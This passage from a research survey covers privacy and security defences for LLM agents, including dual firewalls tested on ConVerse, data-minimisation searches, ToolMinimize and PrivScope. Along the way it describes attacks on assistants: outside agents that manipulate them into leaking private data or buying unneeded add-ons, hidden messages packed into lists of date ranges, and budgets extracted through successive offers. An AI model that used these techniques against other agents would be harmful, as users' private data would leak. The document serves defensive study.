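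The examples came from two fictional users, or personas, in each domain, and included four benign runs per persona and a sample of 38 attacks. To test whether fewer examples would be enough, the researchers generated one new set of rules from a single persona and another from a quarter of the original examples. They tested each set on 12 privacy attacks and 12 security attacks (attempts to make the assistant act against the user's wishes). Without firewalls, ten privacy attacks and six security attacks succeeded. With the original rules, none did. The one-persona rules let through one privacy attack, and the quarter-size set let through one security attack. The method apparently needs few examples, but 24 attacks are too few to show which kinds of example matter.

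### The ConVerse tests

The main tests use a benchmark for conversations between agents from *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025). Gomaa and Abdelnabi also worked on the firewalls. Of the benchmark's 864 attacks, 611 target private data and 253 are meant to manipulate the assistant into actions such as buying extras, cancelling appointments or sending harmful emails. The benchmark covers travel planning, property purchases and insurance, with four personas in each domain. The first version of the firewalls was tested against fewer than ten attacks.

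The assistant can search the user's emails, calendar, medical records and financial documents. The outside agent offers real options from a database, such as hotels or insurance policies, and works its attack into the negotiation over several turns. Gomaa and colleagues divide the private data it seeks into three groups:

- unrelated data, such as an employer's name when planning a holiday
- related but private data, such as the dates of past trips
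- related and useful data, which the assistant should share only in a less specific form, such as "needs guest accommodation" instead of the names and home city of visiting parents

GPT-5 judges whether the assistant has disclosed the target, using text that the researchers marked in advance. For the third group, it also compares the disclosure with an acceptable abstraction. Utility has two parts, coverage and quality. Coverage is the share of required plan components that the assistant completed, and the quality rating is based on how well the chosen options suit the user.

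Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues ran the firewalls with four models. In each run, the same model played the assistant, the outside agent and the simulated vault. These are the results for travel planning, with coverage measured during the privacy attacks. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Firewalls | Successful privacy attacks | Successful security attacks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 88.5 | 55.3 | 96.6 |
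| GPT-5 | Both | 7.8 | 3.3 | 95.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 55.8 | 4.4 | 95.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Both | 7.3 | 1.1 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 67.2 | 32.6 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Both | 9.2 | 2.3 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 27.6 | 19.0 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both | 8.1 | 1.2 | 96.2 |

Without protection, GPT-5 leaked far more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it also completed more of the plan. With both firewalls, all four models leaked at similar rates. This suggests that leakage then depended mostly on the firewalls and much less on the choice of assistant.

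For privacy attacks on GPT-5, abstraction alone cut the success rate from 88.5% to 29.3%, and conversion alone cut it to 20.7%. Conversion hides none of the user's data, but an assistant that never receives a question about prescriptions is less likely to mention them. Using both reduced the rate to 7.8%, because abstraction also limits what the assistant can reveal unprompted. For security attacks, conversion alone cut the success rate from 55.3% to 1.1%, while abstraction alone cut it to 30.8%. With both firewalls the rate was 3.3%, which is not clearly different from 1.1% given the number of attacks.

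Results were weaker outside travel planning. Across all three domains, the success rate of privacy attacks fell from 84.7% to 10.2% for GPT-5 and from 72.9% to 16.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. The 16.8% is more than twice the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 in travel planning alone.

Utility mostly held up. GPT-5's average quality rating in travel planning rose from 8.07 to 8.42 during privacy attacks. The researchers suggest that the assistant planned better with less irrelevant data and fewer distractions. Some of the improvement may come from stopping the attacks, because these scores come from conversations with a hostile agent. However, GPT-5's coverage across the three domains fell from 96.6% to 91.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by about four points in travel planning.

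The rules also worked for users whose data wasn't used to make them. With GPT-5, 6.4% of privacy attacks succeeded against the two travel personas used to learn the rules and 9.1% against the other two. The other two had different data but faced attacks from the same benchmark, so the comparison is better evidence about new users than about new kinds of attack.

### Abstraction against all-or-nothing filtering

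Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues adapted AirGapAgent for the same setting. Before the conversation, GPT-5 decided whether each item in the vault was relevant to the holiday and passed it in full or blocked it. They then ran every attack on the two travel personas used for rule learning:

| Target | All-or-nothing filter, successful attacks | Both firewalls, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Related and useful data | 76.2% | 23.8% |
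| Related but private data | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| Unrelated data | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| All private data | 67.3% | 5.5% |
| Security attacks | 27.3% | 4.5% |

The result for useful data supports abstraction. But the lack of abstraction doesn't explain why the filter also failed on 64.6% of attacks on unrelated data, which it should have blocked. The likely reason is that the vault contains items, such as emails, that mix useful and private details. One ConVerse email gives a couple's housing needs alongside a fertility appointment and a father's new job title. A filter that treats the email as one item has to release or block all of it.

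The comparison also gives the dual design two advantages unrelated to abstraction. The dual design includes the Language Converter, whereas the adapted AirGapAgent received the outside agent's messages in full. It also had rules learned from conversations involving the same two personas. The dual design's 29.3% without conversion is a fairer measure of abstraction, although that test covered all four travel personas. This is still much lower than 67.3%, so abstraction probably accounts for much of the improvement, but not all of it.

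### Why some attacks still succeeded

The researchers examined every remaining failure by hand. In most privacy failures, the assistant shared the right type of information in too much detail. It might give an exact sum instead of a range, or mention hypertension and cholesterol when "cardiovascular monitoring needs" would have been enough. In another case, it said "rock climbing and scuba diving" where the answer key expected "high-risk adventure activities". Counting this as a failure is debatable, because an agency would struggle to book a diving trip without knowing that the user wants to dive.

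Other failures came from fields that contained more than their names suggested. One rule allowed sharing recent claim history because an insurer may need it. But the record was free text that listed specific equipment and amounts, so those details were shared too. Better rules could fix this case, though someone would first have to notice the problem.

About three-quarters of the remaining security failures involved products the user did not need. The outside agent proposed a real insurance add-on with a valid type and price, and the assistant accepted it even though the outside agent used no sales talk. In the rest, the assistant made the mistake without outside influence. One user asked it to tell a manager about some unavailable dates, and it also sent details of the holiday.

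### What permitted fields can still carry

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues describe their guarantees as structural and say they hold however sophisticated the attack is. This is largely true of the Language Converter, in the narrow sense that if the program works correctly, the assistant receives only listed fields with valid values. But those values may be false, since a made-up price is still a valid number, and removing the sales talk may also remove signs that an offer is dubious. The researchers leave such fraud to other safeguards, such as booking confirmations, legal liability and checks against trusted price data.

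Permitted values can also carry hidden messages. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a related design that allows simple values such as whole numbers and yes/no answers but bars free text. It also limits the length of lists, because an attacker could encode text in a long one. The dual-firewall design's travel fields include a list of alternative date ranges with no stated length limit. One year allows about 66,000 pairs of a start date and a later end date, so each range can carry about 16 bits, and ten ranges could carry 160 bits, or 20 characters of text. The assistant would still have to decode the text and follow it, which seems unlikely unless something else told it to.

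The assistant's messages are a wider channel because it writes them in ordinary language. They can include anything it has received from the firewalls, as well as anything in the user's original instruction, which doesn't pass through the Data Abstraction Firewall. In one property example, the firewall changed a budget of $450,000 to "mid-range budget", but the assistant still told the seller's agent that the budget range was $400,000–450,000, probably taking the figures from the instruction.

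An outside agent can learn a budget even if the assistant never states it. The outside agent can offer a property at one price, see whether the assistant objects, and adjust the next offer. If the assistant knows the exact limit and always answers according to it, each reply can halve the range of possible limits. Ten offers would narrow a $50,000 range to about $50. If the assistant knew only an abstracted budget range, it could reveal no more than the ends of that range.

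Several vague facts can also identify someone when combined. In the researchers' main example, the agency learns that two adults and two children are leaving the Paris area with €8,000, that one has a strawberry allergy, that they need wheelchair access, and that they are unavailable on 10 and 12 June. Few families would match all of this. The researchers acknowledge this risk of re-identification, since the firewall does not formally calculate what the fields reveal together. They argue that abstraction still leaks less than releasing the same fields in full. But a strict all-or-nothing filter might withhold some of those fields, and would then leak less than abstraction.

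### Attackers who adapt to the firewalls

The outside agent in ConVerse can change its wording during a conversation, but Claude Sonnet 4 generated the attacks in advance, so they were not tailored to these firewalls. The agent is also told to give up an attack after a few turns if the assistant resists. A more determined attacker could study the field list and ask only questions that it permits. Gomaa and colleagues list automated attack search and human testers as future work.

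Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacks on an email assistant showed that an attacker's persistence can matter a great deal. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark in which the attacker reads earlier replies and changes its approach between rounds. When they counted only its first turn, 0–1% of attacks succeeded, too few to tell good defences from bad ones. A persistent attacker could not get a forbidden field past the Language Converter by rewording alone, but it could look for permitted fields that reveal more than the designers intended. The ConVerse results don't show how often that would work.

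In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, a separate evaluation, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tried new attacks on part of the design. They assumed that the assistant could legitimately hold the exact data, so they switched off Data Abstraction and used the converter to filter outgoing information. In one attack, the outside party asks the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document. In another, the outside party supplies a mixture of true and false records and asks the assistant to delete the false ones. The remaining records show which ones were true, although the assistant has written nothing private.

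Across five attacks, between 18.6% and 63.9% of the sensitive items leaked, and the assistant completed only 25.1% of harmless tasks. Shim and colleagues removed one of the two firewalls and changed what the other does, so these figures do not measure the full dual-firewall design. They still support the decision to filter what the assistant reads, because an assistant that knows only "London region" cannot confirm a street address by leaving it in a document.

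### Domains without learned rules

The researchers learned separate rules for each of the three domains and do not recommend reusing them in other domains, because the right flow of information depends on the context. Booking a dentist would need new field lists and abstraction rules. Without a field list, the checking program would drop every field, and the assistant would receive no information from the dental practice.

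Reusing the travel rules would cause less obvious problems. The firewall would let appointment dates through but remove a request for the patient's medications before an anaesthetic. The assistant would never receive the request, so it could not raise it with the user, as AirGapAgent can. The researchers suggest adding benign examples when a field list proves too strict, but this helps only after someone has noticed the missing request.

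Some tasks may not suit a field list. The converter works best when most messages consist of dates, prices and choices. If two agents are writing code or discussing an essay, most of the content is free text, and replacing it with identifiers would leave the assistant with little to work with. Data Abstraction could still make the user's records less specific, but the assistant would have to read the other agent's words in full, including any attempt to manipulate it.

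## Measuring the least a model needs to be told

AirGapAgent's minimiser and the Data Abstraction Firewall both rely on a language model to judge what data a task needs. Neither design tests whether the processor could have done the task with less. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2026) tests this by hiding different parts of a prompt and comparing the answers. It covers only single prompts to a model, with no tools or outside parties, so its results apply most directly to the boundary between a user's device and a cloud model.

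### The minimum as an optimisation problem

A prompt x contains n sensitive spans, which are short pieces of text such as a name, a date or a diagnosis. The minimiser does one of three things with each span:

- retain it unchanged
- abstract it, for example by replacing "New York" with "a city in the U.S."
- redact it, leaving a placeholder such as NAME1 that gives only the type

Redacting a span protects it more than abstracting it, and abstracting it protects it more than retaining it. Let a be the list of n actions and τ(x; a) the prompt that results. The processor F answers this prompt, and a recovery step R then puts the hidden details back into the answer. The minimal disclosure is the solution to:

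```
maximise    Priv( τ(x; a) )
subject to  Util( R( F(τ(x; a)) ) ) ≥ γ
```

Priv stands for the privacy of the prompt, Util for the quality of the restored answer and γ for the lowest acceptable quality. A version of the prompt that lowers the answer's quality below γ is ruled out, however private it is. *Sanitizing Sensitive Prompts for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that starts from a privacy guarantee instead. It encrypts values that matter only for their format, such as card numbers, and adds noise to values such as ages and salaries.

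Zhou and colleagues set γ so that the answer may not get worse at all. For open-ended prompts, GPT-4o passes or fails the restored answer by comparing it with the processor's answer to the original prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the processor must pick the correct option five times in a row. A second model, the comparator, reads two versions of the same prompt and picks the more private one or rates them equal, so privacy has no numerical score.

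### Searching a prompt with three sensitive spans

Suppose a user writes, "I'm Anna Weber and I take warfarin for atrial fibrillation. What should I ask my dentist before having a tooth out?" The sensitive spans are the name, the drug (a blood thinner) and the condition (a heart rhythm disorder). With three possible actions for each, there are 3³ = 27 versions of the prompt.

The first stage of the search runs six tests, redacting and then abstracting each span while retaining the other two. If a span fails both tests, the search retains it from then on. If it passes only when abstracted, the search never redacts it. In this example all six tests might pass, because a capable model can guess from the condition that the hidden drug is a blood thinner, and if the condition is hidden, the word "warfarin" is enough to pass. The first stage would then rule out none of the 27 versions.

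The second stage begins with the most private version, in which all three spans are redacted. Whenever a version fails, the search adds to a queue every version that relaxes one span by one step, from redacted to abstracted or from abstracted to retained. The comparator sorts the queue, and the search tests the most private version next. It might go like this:

| Test | Name | Drug | Condition | Result |
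|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Redacted | Redacted | Redacted | Fails, because nothing points to a bleeding risk |
| 2 | "A patient" | Redacted | Redacted | Fails for the same reason |
| 3 | Redacted | "A blood-thinning drug" | Redacted | Passes |

The first failure puts three versions in the queue. The comparator ranks the one with "a patient" first, since it reveals almost nothing. That version fails too, so the search adds three more, which leaves five in the queue. The next version passes, and the search stops after testing three of the 27. The user's device then changes "the blood-thinning drug" in the answer back to "warfarin".

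Any version the search has not reached is a relaxation of one already in the queue, so it should be no more private than that one. The first version to pass is therefore the most private one that works, as long as the comparator ranks versions consistently. Zhou and colleagues do not assume it does, because people's own privacy preferences can be inconsistent. The number of versions also grows quickly with the number of sensitive spans. Their prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, average about seven spans, and seven spans allow 2,187 versions.

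### Checking the judges against people

The comparator is a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 4,840 pairs of versions that OpenAI's o3 had labelled. It agreed with human annotators 71% of the time on 150 pairs, and 89% of the time on the 73 pairs where at least four-fifths of the annotators agreed with one another. For about half the pairs, then, the annotators didn't clearly agree on which version was more private.

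GPT-4o's judgements of answer quality matched the majority of human annotators in about 69% of cases when the annotators agreed only weakly, and in about 94% when they were unanimous. In a separate study, 90 participants preferred the answer to the original prompt in 32.6% of judgements and the answer to the minimised prompt in 30.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. When the researchers let quality drop by one point on a ten-point scale, those figures became 42.5% and 26.6%, which supports the strict standard.

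GPT-4o also found the sensitive spans and wrote the abstractions. Any detail it missed stayed in every version of the prompt but did not count as disclosed.

### What nine models needed

Zhou and colleagues ran the search on 315 open-ended prompts from ShareGPT and a similar collection, WildChat. They also used 218 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and CaseHOLD, a set of legal ones. They kept only questions that all nine models answered correctly with nothing hidden. These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of sensitive spans:

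| Processor | Open-ended: redacted | Open-ended: abstracted | Open-ended: retained | Multiple choice: redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 98.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8 | 11.2 | 14.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9 | 12.0 | 18.1 | 91.7 |
| Exaone Deep 32B | 60.4 | 17.4 | 22.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3 | 11.0 | 69.7 | 32.1 |

GPT-5 needed the exact text of about one in 18 sensitive spans, while the smallest Qwen model needed more than two-thirds. The minimum depends on the processor because the test uses that processor's own answers. A strong model can work around a placeholder by using the rest of the prompt or giving advice that fits any value, while a weak model may lose track of the question. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Exaone Deep needed more spans than a Qwen model less than a quarter its size. Some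 of the smallest model's apparent need may also be noise, because a model with erratic answers can fail the test even when the hidden detail is irrelevant.

The multiple-choice figures probably overstate how much a minimiser could hide in practice. The answer options remain visible, and Zhou and colleagues raise the possibility that the questions were in the models' training data. A model that had memorised an answer could give it even with the patient's symptoms removed.

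The redacted spans were mostly the same for the larger models. On ShareGPT, 85% of the spans redacted for either GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 were redacted for both. For abstracted spans, the overlap was only 26%. A minimiser built for one strong processor could therefore reuse most of its redactions with another, but would have to choose its abstractions again.

### Predicting the minimum without a search

A practical minimiser has to decide in one pass. Zhou and colleagues gave models a prompt with its sensitive spans marked and asked them to choose an action for each span, with the goal of hiding as much as possible without harming the answer. They compared these choices with the minimum disclosure that the search had found for GPT-5.

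Most predictions disclosed too much. On ShareGPT, GPT-5 chose to redact 13.8% of spans, abstract 55.7% and retain 30.5%, although the search had shown that it could do without most of them. Qwen2.5-7B abstracted 98.7% and Mistral Small 97.1%. The models tended to send a vaguer version of details they could have left out. Part of the difficulty is that the minimum disclosure depends on which model will answer the prompt, and the instruction did not include that information.

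Zhou and colleagues attribute the preference for abstraction to the models rather than the wording of the instruction, because it persisted when they removed the ranking of the three actions. This holds for ShareGPT, but the wording evidently matters for some tasks. On MedQA, GPT-5's share of redactions rose from 54.6% to 82.8% when they removed only the advice to prefer stronger protection if quality stayed the same.

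In a smaller group of cases, the predicted version hid more than the one the search found and still passed the utility test, so the search does not always find the true minimum. The comparator may have ranked versions badly, or the first stage may have ruled out a version that would have worked. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, removed details from 384 prompts one at a time and in pairs. The effect of removing two details often differed from the sum of their separate effects, so testing details one at a time can mislead.

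### Training a small local minimiser

The search cannot protect a live prompt from an untrusted provider. Judging Anna Weber's minimised prompt requires the processor's answer to the original, so the provider would receive her name, drug and condition in the first query. Nine more queries would follow, six for the first stage and three for the second. The search is useful for measurement, or for producing training examples from prompts that are not private.

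Zhou and colleagues propose using such examples to train a small model that decides on the user's device what to release. It would have to learn what the remote processor needs, which can be very different from what it would need itself. Qwen2.5-0.5B needs 69.7% of sensitive spans to answer well, so if it went by its own needs, it would send that share to a processor that needs only 5.7%. It could not attempt the prediction test because it failed to produce output in the required format. The researchers also suggest that providers release a matching predictor with each model. A user who distrusts the provider would then have to check that the predictor does not release more than the model needs.

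Training helps small models, although the available evidence comes from other methods. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the decisions of a much larger one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In its stricter mode, the share of sensitive statements left in the prompt fell from 52.6% to 40.5%. The trained model still found only 72.7% of the sensitive statements, compared with 77.4% for the larger model. The larger model was also the judge, which may have biased the results in favour of the model trained to imitate it.

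Making the edits is also difficult. *Privasis* (2026) tested whether models could remove the target details from a text and leave everything else intact. On the standard test, a trained model with 0.6 billion parameters outperformed several models more than a hundred times its size. On a harder test, GPT-5 did best but fully succeeded on only 13.14% of texts.

### From prompts to tool calls

An agent cannot find the minimum by trial and error if its actions have lasting effects. For example, it could not repeatedly book dental appointments to find out which details the practice needs. Designers can instead fix the levels of abstraction in advance, as in PrivScope, or take them from the tool's specification.

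Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, took the second approach. Their program intercepts each tool call and checks it against the tool's list of required and optional fields. It deletes sensitive data from optional fields and makes required fields less specific, using fixed rules for each kind of tool. In one example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist, and the agent tries to send the weather service the name and street address of a cancer hospital. The program changes this to "New York, NY".

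Without the program, 81–88% of tool calls by three models from 2024 contained unnecessary sensitive data. Instructions to protect privacy reduced this to 36–76%. In a test of 307 calls, rewriting cut a weighted count of the unnecessary data by 81.2–92.0%, and every call remained valid. Validity here covers only the fields of each call, not whether the user's whole task succeeded. The approach also relies on whoever writes the specification being honest, since a booking site can mark the employer's name as required without needing it. The program flags specifications that declare every field necessary, but a site could avoid this by declaring all but one necessary.

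### Harmless details that identify someone together

Zhou and colleagues tested whether other models could recover the hidden text from the minimised prompts. Depending on the dataset, the attackers recovered 2.7–7.7% of redacted spans and 5.6–14.9% of abstracted ones. Abstraction therefore exposes more than necessary when redaction would do. But the attackers had only the prompt, could not search the web, and had to guess the exact missing words. The test did not measure whether they could work out who the user was.

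A prompt can identify someone even if none of its hidden values are revealed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding by Latanya Sweeney that postcode, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of people in the United States, though none of the three would do so alone. The comparator reads whole prompts, so it could in principle detect such combinations, but it was trained to match people's sense of privacy, not to estimate the risk of re-identification.

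Language models with web search make this risk more serious. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built synthetic interviews from public facts about real people and asked models to name the person. They then masked names, places and similar terms in 143 interviews that at least one model had solved before masking. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them, often from a job description combined with a project and a time period. Zhou and colleagues hide more types of detail, so this figure does not measure how well their method works.

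Wen and Li also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find identifying passages by learning from successful attacks. Redacting these passages lowered the attackers' average success from 75.1% to 35.1%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary masking. But the redaction changed about six times as much text as masking did, and they did not measure how useful the interviews remained.

Sometimes the identifying detail is part of what the prompt describes, so it can't be hidden as a separate piece of text. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a finance chief "whose wife works at the competitor". On 200 prompts of this kind, redaction and rephrasing together left 94.1% of the identifying phrases at least partly in place. Answering simpler prompts on the user's own device brought this down to 43.6%, mostly because fewer prompts were sent. These figures exaggerate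 how much an outsider could learn, because the measure counts any match of four or more characters.

For an agent, the details also accumulate across calls. One call may contain a district, another a free Thursday afternoon and a third a type of medicine. Each may be the minimum its step needs, but a provider that receives all three from the same account can combine them. Li and Xu's privacy score adds up the sensitive items in each call and does not account for what those items reveal together.

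## PrivScope: trimming what a local agent sends to a cloud model

Some agents run a small model on the user's device and call a larger cloud model only for steps the small one cannot manage. The local model writes the requests sent to the cloud and may draw on anything the agent has stored. *PRIVSCOPE* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for these requests. PrivScope runs on the device and is the minimiser, while the processor is the cloud model, whose operator is honest-but-curious.

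### What the local model puts into a request

The agent stores a profile and a task history. The profile holds stable facts such as the user's address, phone number and insurance details. The task history holds data from earlier tasks, such as search results, past decisions and preferences the model has inferred. The local model combines the user's instruction with data it selects from these stores. It selects data to help complete the task, so it may include anything that looks useful.

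Seeam and colleagues describe three forms of over-disclosure:

- leftovers from earlier tasks, such as the hours the user kept free for a client meeting, in a request for a dentist
- irrelevant details, such as a date of birth in a search for nearby practices
- excessive detail, such as a street address where a neighbourhood would be enough

Research on browser agents suggests that data left over from earlier tasks is a realistic concern. *AgentTell* (2026) reports that agents wrote a secret into memory in 93.3% of sessions where an earlier task required it, and in 25.5% where it did not. Once in memory, the secret leaked in more than 80% of cases in both groups. It leaked to a website rather than a cloud model, but in both settings an old fact re-enters the agent's context during a new task.

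Running part of an agent locally can still expose sensitive details to the cloud. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Edge Agents*, measured what share of sensitive details reached the cloud in 100 office-style tasks. The share was 87.0% when the cloud model GLM-5.3 did all the work, and between 2.7% and 78.7% when a local model shared the work. They also used a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Plus, to represent future local models. Four ways of dividing the work then gave similar completion scores, between 73% and 77%, but exposed between 12.5% and 78.7% of the sensitive details. Exposure was lowest when a router assigned each whole task to one model, and highest when the local model asked the cloud model for advice during the task. Better local models therefore do not remove the need to control what each request contains.

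### A dentist request, step by step

Suppose a user writes, "Find me a dentist near home for a toothache, next Tuesday or Thursday afternoon. They need to take my insurance." The local model's draft adds the user's street address, phone number, insurer and member number, along with the name of a physiotherapist from an earlier booking. It also adds that the user is nervous about treatment, which appears nowhere in the request or the stored data. PrivScope might treat the draft like this:

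| Item in the draft | Source | What the cloud model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Toothache | Request | "Dental concern" |
| Tuesday or Thursday afternoon | Request | The week and "afternoon" |
| Street address | Profile, needed for "near home" | Neighbourhood |
| Insurer | Profile, needed for "my insurance" | Insurer's name |
| Phone number and member number | Profile | Nothing |
| Physiotherapist's name | Task history | Nothing |
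| Nervous about treatment | Unknown | Nothing |

PrivScope first splits the draft into units, each with a type and a source. It looks for exact matches with the stored profile, which helps with member numbers, whose format varies between insurers. It then uses fixed patterns to find items such as email addresses and dates. Finally, it uses spaCy, a text analysis library, to find less regular items such as symptoms and the names of practices.

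Contact details, member numbers and payment details go into a binding table, a list of exact values that never leaves the device. A value's type determines whether it goes into the table, so the local model cannot later decide to release it. Seeam and colleagues reason that the cloud model can find a practice without knowing who the patient is.

*PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar table but leaves a typed placeholder in the text for each hidden value. A cloud model that receives the placeholders BALANCE and RENT can plan to subtract one from the other, and the device then fills in the amounts. PrivScope sends no placeholder for a member number. This reveals less, but the cloud model cannot plan a step that uses the number.

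Both designs can hide only the sensitive details they find. Yuan and colleagues point out that any detail the first step misses passes through unchanged. PrivScope builds its final request from the approved units and the rest of the draft's wording, so an unrecognised detail could stay in the request. Seeam and colleagues list implicit details as future work.

### Which units the cloud needs

The local model next receives all the units together and marks each one as useful or not useful for the cloud search, with a confidence score. If an answer is malformed or has low confidence, the unit stays on the device. PrivScope then applies a different rule to each source:

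- A unit from the current request may go to the cloud if it helps the search.
- A unit from stored data may go only if the current request explicitly depends on it, for instance because the user asks to avoid a practice they have used before. A shared topic is not enough.
- A unit of unknown origin always stays on the device.

Applying the rule for stored data still requires judging what the request depends on. "Near home" clearly depends on the home address, but "somewhere like last time" could refer to the location, the price or the dentist. The rule for unknown origins doesn't require this judgement once PrivScope has labelled the source correctly.

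Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) found in *Need to Know* that 7.2% of the prompts that models rewrote for privacy contained a sensitive detail that the original did not support. In one rewrite, the model invented a pet Chihuahua for a sick child. An invented detail reveals nothing true, but it can mislead the cloud model. An inferred detail may be correct and so reveal private information.

These rules control what leaves the device, but the old data remain in the agent's memory and can enter the next draft. Some other designs instead keep a separate memory for each task.

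### Making the remaining units less specific

PrivScope then chooses how much detail to give about each remaining unit. For common types it has a fixed abstraction hierarchy, ordered here from vague to exact:

- location: region, city, neighbourhood, exact address
- date: month, week, range of days, exact date
- time: part of the day, block of hours, time window, exact time

Symptoms and preferences have no standard hierarchy, so the local model creates one when needed. For a toothache, the levels might be "health concern", "dental concern" and "tooth pain". Some values have no useful vaguer form. If the user needs a practice that accepts a particular insurer, the cloud model needs the insurer's name.

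The cloud model returns a list of practices, and the rest of the work happens on the device. The local model ranks the practices by distance from the exact address, checks the insurance plan's details and removes appointments that clash with the calendar. It then fills in the booking form from the binding table. The agent adds the outcome to the task history, and the rule for stored data applies to it in later requests.

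### Why the levels are calibrated offline

Seeam and colleagues use representative tasks to choose PrivScope's levels of vagueness beforehand. They do this because searching for the vaguest workable level during each task would take repeated calls to the cloud model, as the search by Zhou and colleagues does, and could expose more of the user's data.

For each combination of task type and data type, calibration starts with the vaguest level and adds detail until the answer is usable. For example, if the suggested practices are too far away, it makes the location more exact. If none of the suggested times works, it refines the date or time. During a real task, PrivScope looks up the stored level and sends one request. Calibration may take many cloud calls, but designers can run it on invented users.

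Seeam and colleagues also argue that gradually adding detail to a live request would reveal little more than sending the final version at once. If the final version names a neighbourhood, an earlier version that named only the city adds almost nothing. This holds only if each version keeps or refines every detail from the one before. If the first version gave a neighbourhood and a month, and the second gave a city and an exact date, the operator would have both the neighbourhood and the exact date, although neither version contained both.

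Fixed levels cannot suit every user. Giving only the name of the city or town may be precise enough for a user in a small town but too broad for one in London. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that the right level may also depend on the cloud model. PrivScope stores levels by task and data type but not by cloud model, so switching providers might require recalibration.

### The test on medical bookings

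Seeam and colleagues tested PrivScope on 100 synthetic requests for medical appointments. They sampled 50 combinations of needs and personal details and had GPT-4o-mini write two requests for each. In one request, a night-shift worker with eczema and a possible sexually transmitted disease wants an appointment that fits with a bus after six.

The main test ran Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model, on a laptop. The cloud models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the agent made one cloud call per task. The researchers compared PrivScope with sending the draft unchanged and with two common ways of cleaning text.

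One was Microsoft's *Presidio*, an open-source toolkit that finds personal data using name recognition, fixed patterns, rules and checksums. Microsoft warns that it may miss some sensitive information. The other was a prompted rewrite, in which the local model rewrote the draft following a general instruction to be careful with unneeded private details.

All figures are percentages:

| Measure | No protection | PrivScope | Presidio | Prompted rewrite |
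|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks revealing at least one sensitive fact | 96.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
| Average share of sensitive facts revealed | 81.2 | 56.0 | 58.2 | 63.2 |
| Private values recovered by an attacking model | 64.3 | 23.1 | 29.3 | 39.6 |
| Task success, GPT-4o-mini | 87.0 | 82.0 | 73.0 | 86.0 |
| Task success, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.0 | 84.0 | 63.0 | 85.0 |
| Task success, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
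| Candidate recall, GPT-4o-mini | – | 54.1 | 25.5 | 49.9 |
| Candidate recall, Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 69.6 | 7.5 | 58.8 |
| Candidate recall, Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 24.7 | 21.3 | 16.9 |

The attacking model recovered 23.1% of private values with PrivScope and 64.3% without protection. Leakage of profile facts fell from 17.7% to 0%, and Seeam and colleagues attribute this drop to the binding table. Filtering a request took about three seconds.

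A task counts as successful if at least two of three judging models find usable options or next steps in the cloud model's answer, even if no booking is completed. PrivScope lowered task success by about five points with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and the prompted rewrite did slightly better. Claude Haiku usually gave general advice instead of naming specific practices, even without protection, so its scores are weak evidence about any of the filters.

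Candidate recall is the share of practices in the answer to the unprotected request that also appear in the answer to the filtered one. PrivScope had the highest recall with all three cloud models. A recall of 54.1% may overstate the user's loss of good options, because a language model may name different practices when it receives the same request twice, and a vaguer location could produce different but equally suitable ones. Running the unprotected requests twice would show how much of the difference is chance.

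Presidio took only 0.04 seconds per request, but its low recall suggests it removed details the search needed. Agyemang and colleagues also found that replacing names and similar details with placeholders lowers answer quality. In their tests with small models, LLM judges preferred the answer to the original prompt about 75–80% of the time.

### Why most tasks still revealed a sensitive fact

Even with PrivScope, 88% of tasks revealed at least one sensitive fact, compared with 96% without protection. Most of these facts came from the user's request rather than the agent's memory. On average, PrivScope let through 56.0% of all sensitive facts but only 3.3% of those stored in memory.

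The test's design helps explain this. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to copy every sensitive fact word for word into the request, presenting medical facts as reasons for the visit and personal circumstances as constraints. The cloud model may need some of these facts, because eczema is a reason to look for a dermatologist and a bus timetable limits which appointments are possible.

The test labels facts as sensitive without recording whether the search needs them, so the 88% is not a rate of over-disclosure. Huang, Cao and Yang label needed and unneeded details separately, so they can measure both over-disclosure and the removal of useful information. The 88% still matters to a user who wants to keep a diagnosis from the cloud provider even when the search needs it.

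In the reported results, 92% of PrivScope's tasks revealed at least one fact from the stored profile or task history, but only 88% revealed any sensitive fact. Under the stated definitions, the first rate can't be higher than the second. The results for the other three methods have the same contradiction. The overall rate for sensitive facts may have counted only those from the current request.

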